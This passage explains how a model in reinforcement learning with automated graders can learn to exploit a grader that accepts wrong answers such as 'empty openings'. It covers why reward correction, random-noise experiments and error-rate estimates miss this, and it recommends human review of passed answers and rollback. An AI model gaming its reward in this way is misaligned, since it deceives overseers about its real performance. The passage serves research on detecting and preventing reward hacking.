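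Remeasuring the error rates during training doesn't solve this. As empty openings become more common, the grader passes a larger share of wrong answers. If that share rises from 30% to 80%, the updated correction gives 2 for a pass and −8 for a fail, so the empty opening still gets the highest reward. At 90%, the grader passes correct and wrong answers equally often, and the formula divides by zero. Above 90%, uncorrected rewards would on average favour wrong answers. *Rate or Fate?*, by Rad, Filom and colleagues, models training mathematically to work out when a grader's errors only slow learning and when they reverse it.

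Experiments that add errors at random can miss this danger, because a model can't learn to exploit a random error. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* added random errors to the rewards of two small models. The resulting loss of accuracy persisted even when the models wrote many more answers per question. *Delay, Plateau, Or Collapse* used arithmetic tasks to study errors that follow a consistent pattern. Consistent errors that rejected correct answers had effects similar to random errors, but those that accepted wrong answers could do harm that random errors did not.

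Estimates of a grader's error rates can also miss exploitation. Cai and colleagues recheck only rejected answers, which can't reveal that the grader accepts empty openings. El Mansouri and colleagues altered correct solutions, for example by changing numbers, and measured how often the grader wrongly accepted them. A grader may reliably reject those altered solutions and still accept a trick that the model discovers later.

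People therefore have to read a random sample of recently passed answers at intervals during training, along with some of the highest-scoring ones. If they find a new kind of wrong answer that often passes, the team should stop rewarding it, for example by adding a rule that rejects it or by retraining the grader on it. The team should also consider going back to a version of the model being trained from before such answers became common.
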